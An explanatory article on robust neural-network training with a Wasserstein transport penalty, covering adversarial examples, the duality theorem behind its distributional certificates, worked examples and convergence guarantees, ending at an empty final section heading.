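# Robust training with a transport penalty, and the distributional certificates it yields

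## What is training with a transport penalty?

Training with a transport penalty is a method for making machine-learning models, chiefly neural networks, robust to harmful changes in their input data. During training, an optimisation routine acts as an adversary by moving each example to where the model performs poorly, and the model learns from the moved examples. The adversary can move an example any distance, but the penalty grows with the distance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced the method for neural networks in 2017, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Most defences at the time were supported only by experiments, but this one came with a theorem. Under certain conditions, the computation that moves the training examples also yields an upper bound on the model's average loss for every data distribution close enough to the original.

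### Adversarial examples and the hard budget

The loss measures how badly a model does on one example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An example $z = (x, y)$ consists of an input $x$ (such as the pixel values of an image) and a label $y$, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss on $z$ of a network with parameters $\theta$. The goal of ordinary training is to find the $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the training set. If the training set is large enough and later data come from the same source, a low average loss in training usually means a low average loss on the later data.

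That reasoning fails for inputs chosen to do harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by altering each number in a picture by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A misclassified input that is nearly identical to a normal one is called an adversarial example. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They explained that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this change shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large when there are many pixels, even if $\epsilon$ is small. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$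 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples, and it helps: the error rate of that kind of network under the same attack fell to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the remedy into what became its standard form, a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

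$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Since $S$ puts the same fixed limit on every input, this is adversarial training with a hard budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes steps that raise the loss and, whenever a step leaves $S$, returns to the nearest point inside it. Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%.

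If the inner maximum in this formula is small, no permitted change can raise the loss much, but nobody computes that maximum exactly. A network's loss has many local peaks as a function of the input, and gradient steps climb one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the climb from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. This is good evidence that much higher peaks are rare or hard to find, though they granted that isolated ones might still exist. Hard-budget training therefore works with a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

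### Moving a whole distribution

Sinha and colleagues derived their estimate from above using distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research much older than deep learning. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes it as a blend of two traditions. Stochastic programming finds the decision with the best expected result, but assumes that the probabilities are known, which they rarely are. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and protects against the worst single outcome in some set, which can make it too cautious to be useful. Distributionally robust optimization keeps probabilities but treats them as uncertain. It fixes a set of plausible distributions and finds the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set.

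The survey credits Herbert Scarf with the first such study, in 1958, about a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets of distributions defined by only a few moments are very wide, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Later work therefore often used the set of all distributions within some distance of the observed data. That distance can shrink towards zero as more data make the probabilities less uncertain.

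One measure of the distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average transport cost of turning one into the other. The transport cost $c(z, z_0)$ is the adversary's cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$. In the derivations here, it is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two inputs if their labels match and infinite if they differ, so the adversary can alter a picture of a 7 but cannot relabel it as a 1.

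Take a distribution on a line with half its mass at 0 and half at 4, all of it with the same label. A second distribution has half its mass at 1 and half at 4. The cheapest plan leaves the mass at 4 alone and moves the mass at 0 by one unit. That costs ½ for each unit of mass, and it applies to half of the mass, so the average is 0.25. A sillier plan sends the mass at 0 to 4 and the mass at 4 to 1, at an average cost of 6.25. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller figure, 0.25. (Many texts use the squared distance without the half and take a square root at the end. Here all distances between distributions stay in units of transport cost.)

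A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of a given centre. With the two-point distribution as centre and $\rho = 0.25$, the ball contains the distribution just described. It also contains the distributions obtained by moving both points by 0.7, at an average transport cost of 0.245, and by moving a fiftieth of the total mass by 5 units, at an average transport cost of $0.02 \times 12.5 = 0.25$. An adversary that can move each point by at most 0.7 could produce only the second of these three distributions. The ball limits the average transport cost but not how far any one piece of data may move.

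Applied to training, distributionally robust optimization over this ball reads

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, W(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

where $P_0$ is the data distribution, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and the supremum is the average loss under the worst distribution in the ball. It is an attractive objective, and for a deep network a very hard one. The supremum runs over infinitely many distributions, and for a radius chosen in advance there is in general no practical way to compute it.

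### A price in place of a limit

The change that Sinha and colleagues made in 2017 was to stop prescribing the radius. In place of the constraint they put a penalty $\gamma$, the price per unit of transport cost:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W(P, P_0) \Big\}.$$

The adversary may now choose any distribution, but a transport penalty, scaled by $\gamma$, is subtracted from the loss it achieves. A larger $\gamma$ makes the adversary weaker. Moving a constraint into the objective is a standard technique in optimization. It helps here because a duality argument splits the search over distributions into a separate search for each training example. With a smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$, each of those searches has a single peak that gradient ascent can find.

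With a penalty, whoever trains the model can't set the radius directly and can only measure it after the adversary has moved the examples. This achieved radius is the average transport cost of the moves over all the examples. It depends on $\gamma$, the data and the model, and it drifts during training as the model changes. Anyone who wants protection up to a particular $\rho$ has to try different values of $\gamma$ and measure the radius each one gives.

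The same two points illustrate how this differs from a hard budget. Suppose that the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance near the point at 0, but by only 0.2 near the point at 4, and set $\gamma = 2$. The penalty for moving a point by $d$ is then $2 \times d^2/2 = d^2$. The adversary maximises $d - d^2$ at the first point and $0.2d - d^2$ at the second, so it moves them by 0.5 and 0.1. The transport costs of these moves are 0.125 and 0.005, so the achieved radius is their average, 0.065, and the average loss rises by 0.26. A hard budget that allowed each point a transport cost of 0.065 would let both move by about 0.36, and the average loss would rise by only about 0.22. The penalised adversary raises the loss more for the same average transport cost because it moves points farther where the loss is steeper. Doubling $\gamma$ to 4 would halve both moves and cut the achieved radius to a quarter.

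The hard budget lets every input move up to the same maximum distance, whereas the penalty applies the same penalty rate to every input and lets the distances differ. Which model is better depends on what changes the inputs. The hard budget better fits an attacker who tampers with one image at a time and must keep each change invisible. When a camera ages or a population of users slowly changes, there is no fixed limit per input, so a bound on the overall shift fits better.

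### Certificates, and the state of the field in 2017

A certificate is a proof that a trained model behaves acceptably under a whole set of changes, including untested ones. As Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) observe in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, research has concentrated on per-input certificates, which set a fixed perturbation budget for each data point. A per-input certificate proves that the prediction for one input stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size. For example, it might prove that the model gives the label 7 to an image and to every other image within distance 0.5 of it. A distributional certificate proves an upper bound on the average loss or error on every distribution within a stated distance of the data, such as an average loss of at most 0.3 on any distribution within radius 0.1. Transport-penalty training yields a distributional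 certificate, so the model can still be wrong about a particular input.

Interest in proofs of either kind grew because defences without them kept failing. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* showed how to defeat ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that the attack had produced against an undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the defended network instead, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, on purpose or by accident, but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks broke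 six of the seven completely and the other in part.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi gave a talk on their paper at that same conference. Athalye and colleagues left it and one other paper out of their study because both made provable claims. The omission shows that by early 2018 researchers who specialised in breaking defences treated those with provable claims as a separate class, but it isn't evidence of how well the trained networks would have withstood the new attacks.

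Exact verification can also provide proofs, by reasoning exhaustively about whether any permitted input can make a network misbehave, but it is difficult to apply to large networks. The common ReLU unit leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network with $n$ such units can split into as many as $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Their solver splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and often it is not. They used it to prove properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20. These networks were still far smaller than the image classifiers that people were attacking.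 *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the approach to verify convolutional networks, which have long been standard for images.

A proof can take less computation if it establishes a safe but possibly loose bound instead of an exact value. Wong and Kolter proved such bounds for single inputs in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They used a larger convex region to enclose all the activations that a bounded perturbation could produce, and trained the network to minimize the worst-case loss over that region. On unseen inputs, their method is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example, though it also flags some inputs that are not adversarial. Sinha and colleagues also proved a possibly loose bound, but theirs is on the average loss over a distribution.

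In the first preprint versions, the title of their paper began *Certifiable Distributional Robustness*. The final title, also used for the conference version, begins *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness*. The conference version lists three authors, and the 2020 preprint adds Riccardo Volpi as a fourth.

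## How does a search over distributions become one perturbation per example?

The duality argument of Sinha and colleagues replaces the penalised search over distributions with a separate maximisation for each example. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout, so $\ell(z)$ below is short for $\ell(\theta; z)$.

### Two identities

For an example $z_0$, the robust surrogate is the largest value, over all $z$, of the loss at $z$ minus $\gamma$ times the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$:

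$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z \big\{ \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \big\}.$$

It is never smaller than the ordinary loss $\ell(z_0)$, since leaving the example where it is costs nothing. Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper consists of two identities, which hold for any continuous loss and cost. The first concerns the penalised problem:

$$\sup_P \big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] - \gamma\, W(P, P_0) \big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z)].$$

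The second concerns the problem with a prescribed radius $\rho > 0$:

$$\sup_{P:\, W(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z)] \big\}.$$

The only distribution on the right sides is $P_0$. If $P_0$ consists of $n$ training examples, computing the average of $\phi_\gamma$ takes $n$ separate maximisations, one per example. The second identity also requires a search over the single number $\gamma$.

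Sinha and colleagues credit the theorem to Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). Blanchet and Murthy wanted to know how far off a calculated risk, such as an insurer's probability of ruin, could be if the probability model behind it was somewhat wrong. Their version of the theorem also covers losses that jump, as long as the loss takes the higher value at the jump.

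A cap on the average transport cost ties the examples together, because whatever the adversary uses on one example leaves less for the others. Replacing the cap with a fixed penalty per unit of transport cost removes this dependence, so the adversary can choose the best perturbation for each example separately.

### The easy direction

A coupling of $P$ and $P_0$ is a joint distribution $M$ of pairs $(Z, Z_0)$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z_0$ has distribution $P_0$. It amounts to a transport plan, since it fixes how much mass goes from each $z_0$ to each $z$. In terms of couplings, the Wasserstein distance is

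$$W(P, P_0) = \inf_M \mathbb{E}_M[c(Z, Z_0)].$$

By the definition of the surrogate, every pair of points satisfies

$$\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \le \phi_\gamma(z_0).$$

Now average both sides over any coupling $M$. The loss depends only on $z$, which has distribution $P$, and the surrogate only on $z_0$, which has distribution $P_0$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_M[c(Z, Z_0)] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)].$$

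The right side does not depend on the coupling, so the inequality also holds for the cheapest one, and the average cost becomes the Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] - \gamma\, W(P, P_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)].$$

Since $P$ was arbitrary, the supremum over $P$ obeys the same bound, which is half of the first identity. If $P$ also lies in the ball of radius $\rho$, then $W(P, P_0) \le \rho$, and moving the penalty to the other side gives

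$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)].$$

This holds for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so it holds for the $\gamma$ that makes the right side smallest.

The argument requires only that the averages exist, so the loss can have any shape. A certificate depends on this half of the theorem because it makes the right side a valid upper bound for any $\gamma$, though a badly chosen $\gamma$ makes the bound loose.

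### The other direction

To show that there is no gap, one needs a distribution that reaches the bound. For the penalised problem the construction is direct. Let $T(z_0)$ be the point $z$ at which $\ell(z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$ is largest, move every $z_0$ there, and let $P^*$ be the distribution of the moved points. These moves form a coupling, so $W(P^*, P_0)$ is at most their average cost, and therefore

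$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\ell(Z)] - \gamma\, W(P^*, P_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(T(Z_0)) - \gamma\, c(T(Z_0), Z_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)].$$

The easy direction gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides are equal. For positive $\gamma$, the equality also implies that no plan turns $P_0$ into $P^*$ at a lower average cost than these moves, so their average cost, the achieved radius, is the Wasserstein distance $W(P^*, P_0)$.

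For a finite data set, this proof needs repair only when no $z$ attains the supremum. We can then choose a $T(z_0)$ that comes within a small amount of it and let that amount shrink to zero. A continuous $P_0$ is subtler, because we must choose a nearly best $z$ for uncountably many $z_0$ at once, and do so regularly enough that the moved points still have a well-defined distribution. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduced this difficulty to a single condition, the interchangeability principle, which is that the average of the pointwise suprema equals the supremum, over all transport plans that start from $P_0$, of the average. They proved that duality holds exactly when this condition does. Every finite data set satisfies it, and so does every distribution on an ordinary space of vectors, such as pixel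 values.

When the radius $\rho$ is prescribed, the short proof by Zhang and colleagues starts from the fact that the worst-case average loss $V(\rho)$ is concave in $\rho$, which means that each further unit of radius adds at most as much loss as the one before. If a distribution $P_1$ lies within radius $\rho_1$ and a distribution $P_2$ lies within radius $\rho_2$, the average loss of their half-and-half mixture is exactly halfway between their two losses. Mixing the two transport plans in the same way shows that the mixture lies within radius $(\rho_1 + \rho_2)/2$. Since this holds for every such pair, $V$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $V(\rho_1)$ and $V(\rho_2)$. The same argument works for any other proportions.

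Now draw $V$ as a curve above the $\rho$-axis and lower a straight line of slope $\gamma$ onto it until the two touch. The line meets the vertical axis at height

$$h(\gamma) = \sup_{\rho \ge 0} \big\{ V(\rho) - \gamma\rho \big\}.$$

This height is the value of the penalised problem, because an adversary penalised $\gamma$ per unit of radius gains nothing from a radius larger than its distribution uses. By the first identity, $h(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z)]$. Every such line lies on or above the curve, and since the curve is concave, the lowest line at each $\rho > 0$ passes through $V(\rho)$. The height of a line at $\rho$ is $\gamma\rho + h(\gamma)$, so $V(\rho)$ is the minimum of $\gamma\rho + h(\gamma)$ over $\gamma$, which is the second identity. The step from $V$ to $h$ is the Legendre transform, and applying it a second time recovers $V$.

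The second identity can fail at radius zero. In a counterexample from Zhang and colleagues, all the data sit at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 at $\rho = 0$, but it jumps to 1 at any positive radius because the adversary can then shift all the data slightly. The right side of the identity is continuous in $\rho$, so it equals 1 even at $\rho = 0$.

Earlier proofs needed more advanced tools. Blanchet and Murthy approximated the data space by a growing sequence of compact pieces. Sinha and colleagues used infinite-dimensional convex duality in their own proof for convex, continuous costs. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently proved a very similar theorem, which they posted a few days after Blanchet and Murthy's. Their proof is constructive. It uses the condition that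 the best $\gamma$ must satisfy to build distributions whose loss is arbitrarily close to the worst case.

### How the penalty and the radius correspond

At the $\gamma$ that attains the minimum, the line touches $V$ at $\rho$, so if $V$ is smooth there, $\gamma$ is its slope, the marginal gain in worst-case loss per unit of radius. Blanchet and Murthy proved that if this $\gamma$ is positive, the worst-case distribution, when one exists, uses the whole radius. If $\gamma$ is zero, the radius is already large enough to move all the data to where the loss is highest, so increasing it would not raise the worst-case loss.

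Transport-penalty training instead fixes the slope, and the radius is wherever a line with that slope touches the curve. For a single fixed model, it is easy to find the $\gamma$ that belongs to a given $\rho$, because $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(Z)]$ is convex in $\gamma$ and its derivative is $\rho$ minus the achieved radius. Lowering $\gamma$ increases the achieved radius, so $\gamma$ can be adjusted until that radius matches $\rho$. During training, each update of $\theta$ changes the curve and the point of contact, so the achieved radius drifts.

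Some radii have no distinct penalty $\gamma$. Suppose the loss is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one, and take four correctly classified examples whose transport costs to the nearest misclassified point are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Blanchet and Murthy showed that the surrogate for such a loss is 1 minus $\gamma$ times the cost of reaching an error, or zero if that is negative. The adversary therefore moves an example only when the cost is below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma$ slightly above 2.5, it moves two of the four, which gives an achieved radius of 0.075 and an error rate of 50%. With $\gamma$ slightly below 2.5, it moves three, which raises the radius to 0.175 and the error rate to 75%.

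For a radius of exactly 0.1, the worst distribution moves the two cheapest examples entirely and a quarter of the mass of the third, for an error rate of 56.25%. The second identity gives the same figure at $\gamma = 2.5$:

$$2.5 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.5625.$$

Gao and Kleywegt proved that, for a finite data set, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each example as a whole to a single point, except for at most one example whose mass it splits between two points. If each example has only one best destination, as it does when the inner problem is strongly concave, no example is split.

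### A worked example

Let the data be real numbers with mean square 1, for instance half of them at $-1$ and half at $1$. Take the loss $z^2/2$, so that the average loss on clean data is 0.5, and the cost $(z - z_0)^2/2$, and set $\gamma = 3$. For each $z_0$ the adversary maximises

$$\frac{z^2}{2} - 3\,\frac{(z - z_0)^2}{2}.$$

The derivative, $z - 3(z - z_0)$, is zero at $z = 1.5 z_0$. The second derivative is $-2$ everywhere, so this is the only maximum. Each point therefore moves to 1.5 times its original value. Its loss becomes $1.125 z_0^2$ and the penalty is $3 \times 0.125 z_0^2 = 0.375 z_0^2$, which leaves a surrogate of $0.75 z_0^2$.

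Averaging over the data replaces $z_0^2$ by 1. The average surrogate is 0.75 and the achieved radius is 0.125. By the second identity, the worst average loss over all distributions within that radius is

$$0.75 + 3 \times 0.125 = 1.125,$$

more than double the loss on clean data. The moved points themselves have exactly this average loss, since their mean square is 2.25.

Here one can also find the worst-case loss without duality. At radius $\rho$ the root mean square of the displacements is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so by the triangle inequality the root mean square of the data can grow from 1 to at most $1 + \sqrt{2\rho}$. Stretching every point by the same factor reaches that limit, and so

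$$V(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\big)^2.$$

At $\rho = 0.125$ this is again 1.125. The slope of $V$ is $1 + 1/\sqrt{2\rho}$, which equals the penalty, 3, at this radius, so raising the radius by 0.01 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.03. Other penalties give valid but looser bounds at this radius, such as 1.25 for $\gamma = 2$ and about 1.17 for $\gamma = 4$.

For any $\gamma$ above 1, each point moves to $\gamma z_0/(\gamma - 1)$, the average surrogate is $\gamma/(2(\gamma - 1))$ and the achieved radius is $1/(2(\gamma - 1)^2)$. All of these grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards 1:

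| Penalty $\gamma$ | New position | Average surrogate | Achieved radius | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $1.1 z_0$ | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| 3 | $1.5 z_0$ | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | $2 z_0$ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | $3 z_0$ | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1.1 | $11 z_0$ | 5.5 | 50 | 60.5 |

The radius is most sensitive to the penalty near the bottom of the table. Lowering the penalty from 11 to 3 adds 0.12 to the radius, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 adds 48.

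At $\gamma = 1$ the quadratic terms cancel, and the expression to maximise becomes $z z_0 - z_0^2/2$, which has no upper limit unless $z_0 = 0$. Below 1 the loss grows faster than the penalty, and the surrogate is infinite for every example. Gao and Kleywegt call this critical value, here 1, the growth rate. It is the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost as $z$ moves infinitely far away. The worst-case loss is still finite at every radius, because the slope of $V$ approaches 1 from above but never reaches it, so every radius has a matching penalty above 1.

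If the loss grows faster than the cost, the adversary can raise the average loss without limit, however small the radius $\rho$. Suppose the loss grows like the cube of the distance and the cost like its square. The adversary can then move a share $2\rho/d^2$ of the data a distance $d$, which keeps the average cost at $\rho$. This adds about $2\rho d$ to the average loss, which grows with $d$. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, showed that when the limit is on an average cost, the worst-case loss is either finite at every radius or infinite at every positive one. It is always finite for a loss with a bounded gradient under a squared-distance cost, because such a loss grows at most in proportion to distance. Its growth rate relative to the cost is therefore zero, and its surrogate is finite for any positive $\gamma$. The surrogate may still be hard to compute, because the function being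 maximized can have many local peaks.

The same example shows how strongly the achieved radius depends on the model. If the loss is instead $a z^2/2$, where $a$ stands for something that training changes, and $\gamma$ stays at 3, each point moves by $a/(3 - a)$ times its original value. The achieved radius is 0.02 with $a = 0.5$, 0.125 with $a = 1$, and 2 with $a = 2$. Increasing $a$ fourfold therefore increases the radius a hundredfold, with the same data and penalty. Two models trained with equal penalties may thus be protected over very different ranges, so comparing them requires stating the radii.

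### Keeping the labels fixed

The infinite cost for changing a label takes effect inside the surrogate. For positive $\gamma$, any candidate with a different label contributes minus infinity to the supremum. Only candidates with the original label remain, and with $c_x$ as the cost of changing the input alone, the surrogate becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0, y_0) = \sup_x \big\{ \ell(x, y_0) - \gamma\, c_x(x, x_0) \big\}.$$

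This is a search over inputs alone, which gradient ascent on the pixels can attempt.

This works only if the theorem allows infinite costs. Blanchet and Murthy's 2016 version assumes finite costs, as does Proposition 1, which Sinha and colleagues adapt to fixed labels in an appendix. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) restates Blanchet and Murthy's theorem with infinite costs allowed, and the proof by Zhang and colleagues also covers them. For $\gamma = 0$, Zhang and colleagues define zero times infinity as infinity, so that labels stay fixed even when moving an input carries no penalty.

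The rule also limits which distributions the ball contains. A transport plan that changes the label of any share of the data has an infinite average cost. Every distribution at a finite distance from $P_0$ therefore has the same label proportions as $P_0$. If 10% of the training digits are 7s, the ball contains distributions with thicker, fainter or distorted 7s, but none in which 11% of the digits are 7s. For a medical classifier, the ball would exclude any change in how common the disease is.

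Changing the transport cost changes the adversary. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost for altering pixels outside a small region confines the adversary to that region. Chu allows the cost of changing a label to be finite or infinite. With a finite cost $\kappa$, the adversary relabels an example whenever that raises the loss by more than $\gamma\kappa$, after allowing for any accompanying change to the input. The ball then also includes distributions with some wrong labels or different label proportions.

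## Why does a smooth loss make training tractable, and how well does it work?

Duality leaves one maximisation per training example, and in a deep network each can have many local peaks. Sinha and colleagues removed the extra peaks by pairing a smooth loss with a penalty large enough that its downward curvature outweighs any upward curvature of the loss.

### The threshold

A loss has smoothness constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Such a loss can rise above its own tangent by at most a quadratic:

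$$\ell(z') \le \ell(z) + \langle \nabla \ell(z), z' - z\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\|z' - z\|^2.$$

The transport cost has to curve upward at least as much as half the squared distance, a property called 1-strong convexity:

$$c(z', z_0) \ge c(z, z_0) + \langle \nabla_z c(z, z_0), z' - z\rangle + \frac{1}{2}\|z' - z\|^2.$$

Half the squared Euclidean distance satisfies this with equality. Now multiply the cost inequality by $\gamma$, subtract it from the loss inequality, and write $f(z) = \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)$ for the quantity the adversary maximises. The result is

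$$f(z') \le f(z) + \langle \nabla f(z), z' - z\rangle - \frac{\gamma - L}{2}\|z' - z\|^2.$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the last term is negative and $f$ is strongly concave with constant $\gamma - L$. If the gradient of $f$ is zero at some point, the inequality implies that $f$ is strictly lower everywhere else, so $f$ has only one peak. In the earlier example, the loss $z^2/2$ has $L = 1$, so with $\gamma = 3$ the second derivative of $f$ is $-(\gamma - L) = -2$.

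A penalty above $L$ is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, the loss $-5z^2$ has $L = 10$, but any positive penalty is enough because the loss curves downward. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bases the threshold only on upward curvature, which is never larger than $L$ and can be much smaller.

In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues penalize the full squared distance rather than half of it. This doubles the curvature, so the threshold drops to $L/2$. Doubling their experimental penalties and halving their radii converts them to the units used here.

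Strong concavity also determines how quickly gradient ascent gets to the peak. With half the squared distance as the cost and a step size of $1/\gamma$, each step has a simple form:

$$z_{k+1} = z_0 + \frac{\nabla \ell(z_k)}{\gamma}.$$

The peak $z^\star$ is the point that this step leaves where it is, so the adversary moves an example by the gradient at its destination divided by the penalty. Since the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance,

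$$\|z_{k+1} - z^\star\| \le \frac{L}{\gamma}\,\|z_k - z^\star\|.$$

At $\gamma = 2L$, the remaining distance at least halves with every step, so 15 steps cut it by a factor of more than 32,000. At $\gamma = 1.1L$, the same 15 steps guarantee a reduction by a factor of only about 4. Just above the threshold, there is still a single maximum, but reaching it may take many steps.

### Training on the moved examples

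To train the network, one also needs the gradient of the robust surrogate with respect to the parameters $\theta$. This looks awkward, because changing $\theta$ also changes where the adversary moves the example. Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper gives a simple answer:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z^\star).$$

The gradient of the surrogate is the ordinary gradient of the loss, evaluated at the moved example. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the peak of $f$ slightly, but because $f$ is flat at its peak, this shift has no first-order effect on the height. Only the direct effect of $\theta$ on the loss remains, so training doesn't require differentiating through the ascent steps. If $f$ had two equally high peaks, the surrogate could have a kink, and therefore no gradient, at that $\theta$.

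The formula holds for the loss $az^2/2$ from the earlier example. With $\gamma = 3$ and $z_0 = 1$, the surrogate is $3a/(2(3-a))$, whose derivative at $a = 1$ is 1.125. The moved example is at 1.5, where the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is $1.5^2/2$, also 1.125.

Lemma 1 also bounds how far the peak moves when the parameters change. Let $L_{z\theta}$ be a bound on how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters. Then

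$$\|z^\star(\theta_1) - z^\star(\theta_2)\| \le \frac{L_{z\theta}}{\gamma - L}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|.$$

The proof compares the two peaks. Strong concavity makes it costly for them to lie far apart, while the smoothness in $\theta$ limits how different the two objectives can be. It follows that the surrogate is itself smooth in $\theta$, with constant

$$L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta z} L_{z\theta}}{\gamma - L},$$

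where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. As $\gamma$ falls towards $L$, this constant grows without limit.

Each iteration of Algorithm 1, the training procedure, draws a random example and runs gradient ascent from it on the loss minus the penalty until the value is within some $\epsilon$ of the maximum. It then takes a gradient descent step on the parameters, using the moved example in place of the original. If the parameters must stay in some set, a final projection returns them to it. Hard-budget training has the same two loops, but uses a fixed limit on how far the example can move instead of a penalty.

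Theorem 2 covers this procedure when the loss is not convex in the parameters, as with any deep network. Let $F$ be the average surrogate, $\Delta_F$ a bound on how far $F$ starts above its lowest value, and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of the gradient from a single random example. After $T$ steps with a suitable constant step size,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta_F}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\,\epsilon.$$

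The left side is the average squared gradient over the run. If it is small, most iterates were near stationary points, where the surrogate is nearly flat in $\theta$. A stationary point need not be a good network, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss has no stronger general guarantee. The first term on the right shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so running four times as long halves it.

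The second term comes from stopping the inner search early, and longer training does not reduce it. By strong concavity, a point whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum lies within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/(\gamma - L)}$ of the maximizer. The parameter gradient there is off by at most $L_{\theta z}$ times that distance, and squaring this bound gives the second term. A rough inner search therefore adds limited error, provided $\gamma$ is well above $L$. If the loss is also convex in the parameters, the method converges to the minimum itself, again at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$.

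The theorem makes the strong assumption that all of these constants are the same for every setting of the parameters. For the loss $az^2/2$, no single $L$ works for every $a$, and larger weights likewise tend to make a network's loss less smooth. The guarantee applies to a real training run only if the weights stay where $\gamma$ is above $L$. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking this approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example.

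### Where the argument breaks down

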